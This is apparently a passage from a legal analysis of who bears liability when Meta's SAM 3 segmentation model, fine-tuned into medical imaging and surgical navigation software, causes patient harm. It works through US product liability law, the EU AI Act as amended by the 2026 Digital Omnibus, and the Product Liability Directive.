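The FDA can order changes to a device, but patients seeking compensation usually have to sue under state law. FDA clearance generally doesn't block these lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process, whereas *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocked many claims over devices with full approval.

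Product liability law can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller was careful. The company that sells the finished product is generally liable for its defective parts, so Marlow would be the obvious company to sue.

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers the supplier of a part. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, and many courts use it, though they don't have to. It makes a supplier liable in two situations:

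- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A supplier is therefore usually not liable just because someone put a sound component to an unsuitable use. For example, Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont. When the implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, which had supplied a general-purpose material and had not designed the implants.

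Meta's position looks similar. It supplies a general-purpose model, leaves users to judge whether it suits their needs, and had no part in designing Marlow's software. Knowing that people use SAM 3 in medicine would probably not count as substantial participation, though working directly with a team on a medical product would come closer.

The comparison is weaker if the model itself is defective. DuPont's Teflon was not, but an encoder that loses faint edges might be. Under the Restatement, a plaintiff claiming a design defect must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A patient would therefore need experts to show that Meta could have built a better encoder without making it much worse for other uses.

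### Are model weights a product?

Section 5 applies only if the weights are a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. The weights may not qualify, because a file isn't tangible and Meta gives it away.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. Both reasons could help Meta.

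In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. This ruling is the closest to Marlow's situation, but the judge assumed the allegations were true and decided only that the claims could proceed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

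Giving the model away may not protect Meta. The Restatement also covers companies that provide a product free to promote some other commercial activity, and a patient could argue that Meta releases SAM 3 for that reason. The licence's disclaimers might not bind a patient who never agreed to them. If the patient won, Meta could use the licence's indemnity to demand the money from Marlow, but the indemnity would be worth little if Marlow had gone bankrupt, as Vitek did.

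### The same wrong measurement from three causes

Suppose Marlow's software measured the 61 mm tumour as 59 mm because SAM 3's encoder can't represent a faint edge between tumour and liver. Marlow would have to investigate, report the problem if it met the FDA's threshold, and correct or withdraw the software, even though it couldn't repair the encoder properly. It could also be liable to the patient for selling a defective product. Anyone suing Meta would have to prove that the weights are a product, that they are defective in themselves, and that a better design was feasible. No US court appears to have decided such a case.

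If the cause was poor fine-tuning, the case against Meta is much weaker. Suppose Marlow's annotators outlined tumours as smaller than they were on scans from one type of scanner, and the model learned to do the same. SAM 3 wasn't defective, and Meta took no part in the fine-tuning. The patient could sue Marlow for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and use its training and test records as evidence. Marlow would have trouble defending itself if it had never tested the model on pairs of scans from different machines.

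If a hospital's staff run MRI scans through software that the FDA cleared only for CT, the hospital may be liable. It can be negligent in how it chooses software, trains staff or supervises the software's use, and it is usually responsible for its employees' mistakes. A radiologist who accepts an obviously wrong outline can be negligent too, because a court would ask what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. Marlow might still share the blame, because makers are expected to guard against misuse they can foresee. Medical image files normally record the type of scan, so the software could have rejected an MRI scan automatically.

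In all three cases, the patient must also prove that the error made a difference. Suppose changing drugs promptly would have given the patient a 35% chance of survival, and the delay reduced that to 20%. Of 100 such patients, 80 die after the delay, and 65 would have died anyway. The delay therefore accounts for 15 of the 80 deaths, or 19%, but the traditional rule requires a probability above 50%. Some states let patients recover for the lost chance itself, but mostly in malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals. A patient harmed by an error in Marlow's software could therefore have a better claim against the radiologist who missed the error than against Marlow or Meta.

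## European law: the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act sets rules for building, selling and monitoring AI systems, and its Product Liability Directive determines who must pay when a defective product, including an AI product, causes harm. Both place most of the burden on the company that sells the finished product. They are less clear about what Meta owes that company or its customers' patients.

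Suppose a German company called Velden sells navigation software for liver surgery. It has fine-tuned SAM 3 to outline blood vessels in CT scans. During an operation, the software shows the surgeon where the vessels are and sounds a warning when an instrument comes within 5 mm of one. If the mask puts a vessel's wall 2 mm too far inward, the warning comes when the instrument is only 3 mm away. If the mask leaves out a small branch, the software may not warn the surgeon when an instrument approaches it.

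### Is SAM 3 a "general-purpose" model?

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no way to measure either quality.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

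SAM 3 appears to pass the compute part. The Commission's formula for estimating training compute is

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of each chip and $U$ the share of that speed the training achieved. The model card from Carion and colleagues lists about 172,000 hours on A100 chips and 86,000 hours on H200 chips. The Commission's examples assume that training achieves half the peak speed, and they use peak speeds of 300 trillion operations per second for an A100 and 989 trillion for an H100. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the total is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. SAM 3 would fall below the threshold only if its training had achieved less than about 20% of peak speed.

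SAM 3 fails the other part of the test because, although it can read a phrase, it returns masks, boxes and scores. Counting a mask as a kind of image would not settle the question, since the guidelines exclude even some models that generate images. In one of their examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to increase the resolution of pictures doesn't count as general-purpose because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

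Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test can still count as a general-purpose AI model if it is unusually general. SAM 3 probably doesn't qualify, because it does the same work in every system, which is to find, outline and track objects. Velden could point out that robots, laboratories and hospitals all use SAM 3, but most of that variety comes from the programs around the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

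If SAM 3 isn't general-purpose, Meta has no duty under this part of the Act to document the model for regulators, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a text-to-image model trained with half as much computing could have all four duties.

Even a court that disagreed would be unlikely to treat Velden as a developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For SAM 3, this would be about 46,000 H200-hours, while fine-tuning on eight H200s for a week uses 1,344.

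### Who becomes the provider

Most of the Act's other duties apply to AI systems, not models. They are strictest for "high-risk" systems, which include products that need an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws. One of those laws, the Medical Device Regulation, requires such an assessment for software that guides surgery, so Velden's product is high-risk. Velden is its provider, the company with the main legal duties, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name.

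Article 25 covers companies that adapt someone else's system. A company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company that bought a photo-editing program built on SAM 3 and resold it for surgery would become a provider in the last of these ways. A hospital that retrained Velden's software on its own scans might also become a provider, if the retraining counted as a substantial modification.

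When this happens, the original provider has to help the new one. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this help includes supplying enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

Velden needs this information from Meta, but the duty falls on the original provider of an AI system, and Meta released a model. Velden could argue that the checkpoint and the code that runs it together form a system. The Act's preamble weakens this argument because it says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

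Even if Velden won that argument, the duty wouldn't apply if Meta had clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The SAM License forbids some uses but not surgery, so Meta probably hasn't done this.

### The written agreement with a component supplier

Another paragraph of Article 25 is closer to Meta's situation. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplied parts, so the rule now plainly covers models like SAM 3.

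Suppliers that release "tools, services, processes, or components" to everyone under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The better reading is that an ordinary model can qualify if its licence does, because there would have been no need to exclude general-purpose models if "components" didn't include models. A strict reader could still conclude that models never qualify, because the Omnibus didn't add "AI model" to this second list.

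If SAM 3 isn't a general-purpose model, Meta avoids the Act's documentation duties for such models and may also avoid the written agreement.

### Does the SAM License count as free and open source?

The Commission's guidelines explain what "free and open-source" means for general-purpose models. They don't directly govern the exemption in Article 25, but a regulator would probably start from them.

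The SAM License meets several of the conditions because it permits free use, modification and distribution. It also requires modified versions to stay under the same licence, a requirement the European Commission accepts.

The use restrictions are a bigger problem. A licence must generally allow any use, although it may include proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria. A ban on illegal weapons might pass this test, but a ban on all military or nuclear uses, which may include civil nuclear work, is harder to justify. The clause against reverse engineering is also hard to reconcile with the freedom to modify.

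Meta also requires people to share contact information before they download SAM 3.1. The Commission treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. If Meta uses those details for anything beyond security, the model wouldn't count as free by the Commission's standard.

The licence therefore probably doesn't qualify, although no court or regulator appears to have decided this. If it doesn't, Meta and Velden would need a written agreement about technical help. The SAM License is a written agreement, but it doesn't require Meta to provide such help.

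Velden wouldn't have this problem with SAM 2, because the Apache licence is clearly free and open source. Velden would need no agreement with Meta, but it would have no right to Meta's help either. With SAM 3, it may need an agreement that Meta has little commercial reason to sign. Meta could solve this for every integrator by publishing standard terms. The Act also allows the EU's AI Office to recommend a voluntary model contract.

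The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaking these parts of Article 25. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If Velden had a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €600,000. Meta might not be fined, because the new provision covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention companies that only supply a component.

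### Accuracy, attacks and training data

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. It sets no minimum score. Velden could nominally comply by publishing a Dice score, but a surgeon would learn more from the error in the distance to the vessel wall and the share of small branches that the software misses.

Providers must also take suitable measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to fool the model. Because the known defences for SAM's encoder recover little accuracy, Velden would have to rely mostly on measures outside the model, such as checking the checkpoint's hash and restricting who can alter scans on the hospital's network.

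The rules on training data are harder to apply. Article 10 requires providers to use suitable data for training, validation and testing, and to examine it for possible biases. Velden can document the CT scans it used for fine-tuning, but it can't examine everything Meta used to train SAM 3. The Act requires a provider to describe how it used pre-trained systems from other companies, which suggests that the provider needn't retrace all of those companies' work. It remains unclear how much the provider must find out about the original training data.

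Human oversight has limits too. The provider has to design the system so that people can supervise it and are aware of automation bias, but a surgeon can't compare a mask with a vessel that is still hidden inside the liver. The most useful review would therefore take place before the operation, when a radiologist can compare the masks with the scan.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, Velden must collect and analyse data on its software's performance throughout the software's lifetime. It could, for example, ask hospitals to report every vessel that surgeons found in a different place from where the software showed it. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

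Article 73 of the AI Act normally requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 days for a death. For AI that is itself a medical device, this duty covers only violations of fundamental rights. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report serious injuries within 15 days, and deaths or unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health within 10.

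If a patient bleeds because the software missed a vessel, Velden will therefore report the injury mainly under the device rules. Those rules don't require Meta to warn other companies that use SAM 3 in surgery. These companies may hear of the problem only if a regulator notices a pattern or Velden publishes its findings.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the main duties for AI in medical devices by one year, to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Article 25, so Velden has until then to obtain any agreement it needs from Meta.

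| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models began |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device rules can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |
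| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus didn't delay the part of the Act that contains the rules on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* describes the monitoring requirement as in force with a grace period. The rule that classifies Velden's software as high-risk doesn't take effect until August 2028, so the duty to monitor it under the AI Act probably starts then too. Velden must already monitor it under the Medical Device Regulation.

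Medical devices remain fully within the AI Act for now. The same independent body can check Velden's software against the AI Act and the medical device rules in one procedure. The Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited where the device rules offer equal or better protection. This power covers the Article 25 duty to make a written agreement, which the Commission could in principle limit before it takes effect for medical devices.

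According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025, which would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices. Velden therefore can't yet be sure which law will contain its detailed duties in 2028.

Robots already follow a different route because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A camera system that only improves a robot's speed or checks product quality normally isn't high-risk, but one whose failure would endanger people can be. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this classification depends on realistic failures as well as the maker's stated purpose.

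The Omnibus also clarified how the Act treats older products. If Velden lawfully sells one copy of its software before August 2028, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new high-risk requirements. A significant design change ends this protection. Replacing SAM 3's encoder to fix a weakness could count as one, so Velden might save money by leaving the weak encoder in place. The 2030 deadline limits this incentive for software intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals. Duties under the device rules and the threat of lawsuits limit it for other software.

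### Software and models as products

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. An injured person has to prove that a company's product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law still applies to earlier ones. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date to 8 December.

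A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. Two months before that deadline, it is unclear how many of the 27 member states will be ready. If a country is late, an injured patient generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Its courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

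The Directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, a question on which US courts disagree. Its preamble mentions AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. It excludes mere source code, which it classes as information. SAM 3's weights aren't source code, and a component can be any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product, so a court would probably treat them as a component.

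### When Meta could be liable

Velden is liable for its finished software, including any defect in SAM 3. Meta can also be liable if SAM 3 is defective and made Velden's software defective. The patient could then claim the full damages from either company, and could collect all of them from Meta if Velden had no money.

One of Meta's main defences would be that the defect lay in the design of Velden's software, for example because Velden chose a general-purpose model for a task that needed a specialised one. Meta could make a similar argument under the US rule on component suppliers.

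Meta could also claim the exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The test is stricter than the one in Article 25 of the AI Act, because an open licence isn't enough. According to the Directive's preamble, supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Meta earns nothing directly from SAM 3, but its claim looks weak because it collects contact details, uses the model in its own products and restricts what others may do with it.

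Even if a court accepted the exclusion, Velden would be liable for the defect in SAM 3, because a company that builds free software into a commercial product is responsible for that software's defects.

The SAM License can't prevent a patient from suing, because the Directive doesn't allow companies to limit their liability to injured people by contract. The indemnity might still be enforceable between the two companies, in which case Meta could recover the €400,000 from Velden if Velden could pay. The Directive expressly allows small software makers to agree with their customers that the customers won't seek reimbursement from them for claims. It has no such rule for a company of Meta's size, so whether the indemnity is enforceable would depend on the contract and national law.

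Velden is more likely to be able to pay than the US jaw-implant maker that went bankrupt. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient cannot know what happened inside Velden's software. But if the patient presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order Velden to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, logs and the masks from the operation. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

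The court will presume that the software was defective in any of these situations:

- Velden fails to disclose the evidence.
- The software broke a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

The presumption about safety rules connects the two laws. From August 2028, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. If Velden's software keeps no such log, the patient can use that breach to support a presumption of defect, and the Directive's preamble gives missing logs as an example. Velden could still present evidence that the software worked properly.

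Another presumption can help patients when a product is technically complex. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty. A patient could therefore succeed without explaining why an encoder lost a vessel.

These rules would help less in a claim against Meta, which has records of how it trained SAM 3 but none of the operation. The patient would first have to learn, perhaps through disclosure by Velden, that Velden's software contains SAM 3.

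### Updates and time limits

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within their control. Velden can send updates to hospitals, so it can't use the defence for a vessel-outlining error that appears when a hospital installs a new scanner.

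It is less clear whether SAM 3 stays within Meta's control. Meta can publish a better checkpoint but can't install it in Velden's software. Releasing a better version also doesn't by itself make the old one defective, so a patient couldn't win merely by showing that SAM 3.1 would have found the vessel.

An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually expires 10 years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Velden may therefore need to keep each version's exact checkpoint and test records long after it stops selling that version.

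### Which losses count

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with resulting losses such as lost income. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The Directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data.

The Directive doesn't cover property used only for work, or purely financial losses. If Velden's software damaged a hospital's surgical instrument, or a factory's robot crushed the factory's own parts, the owner would have to rely on its contract or other national law. A laboratory that published a false finding because of biased masks would have no claim under the Directive either.

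### A missed vessel, a narrow vessel and an old scan

Suppose SAM 3's encoder can't represent a thin branch of a liver vein, and fine-tuning doesn't correct this. The mask leaves out the branch, and the surgeon cuts it. Under the AI Act, Velden is responsible for testing and monitoring for such omissions. Velden is also liable to the patient if the omission makes the software defective, and Meta could share that liability if the model itself was defective.

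In countries that have kept this defence, both companies might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument would be harder to make because Zhang, Konz and colleagues had already published evidence of this weakness in earlier SAM models, so Velden had good reason to check for it in SAM 3.

The case is simpler if Velden's annotators drew the vessels 2 mm too narrow and the model learned to do the same. SAM 3 would then have no relevant defect, so Velden alone would be liable as the manufacturer. Once the AI Act's data rules apply, Velden's breach of them could also help the patient establish a presumption of defect.

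Suppose the software works correctly, but the instructions require a scan from the past two weeks and the hospital uses one that is three months old. The tumour has since grown and pushed a vessel aside. From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software and keep its logs for at least six months. The hospital doesn't become the provider merely by ignoring the instructions.

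The patient would have to sue the hospital under national law on negligence or medical contracts, because the Directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, not careless users. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Velden could still be liable if its software made the mistake too easy. Manufacturers have to consider foreseeable misuse, and a warning in the manual doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Velden's software could have checked the scan's date and blocked the file. If a court found the software defective for lacking this check, the hospital's mistake wouldn't reduce what Velden owed the patient. Velden would have to try to recover a share from the hospital afterwards.

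### Is this a fair division?

The strongest reason to make Velden liable first is that the patient can sue it for compensation without first working out which of several companies caused the error. Velden chose SAM 3 and could test the complete system on liver scans. It can also buy insurance and include the cost in its price.

Lighter duties for open-source developers also have benefits, because universities and small developers would struggle to assist every medical company that used their models.

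These arguments support making Velden pay the patient, but they don't justify leaving Velden without information that Meta already has and could publish at little cost. Under the AI Act, Velden would get such information mainly through the written agreement, and a company of its size has little power to make Meta sign one.

The test for general-purpose models adds to this problem because it depends on what a model produces, not on how many safety-critical products contain it. That choice is defensible, since a language model can do far more kinds of work than a segmentation model, and a test based on outputs is easy to apply. But a model could be used in operating theatres across Europe without its developer having any duty to tell the companies using it about its failures. The Commission has said it may change its approach as technology and the market develop. It could then consider a narrower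 duty for widely used models like SAM 3, limited to publishing known failures and warning integrators about new ones.
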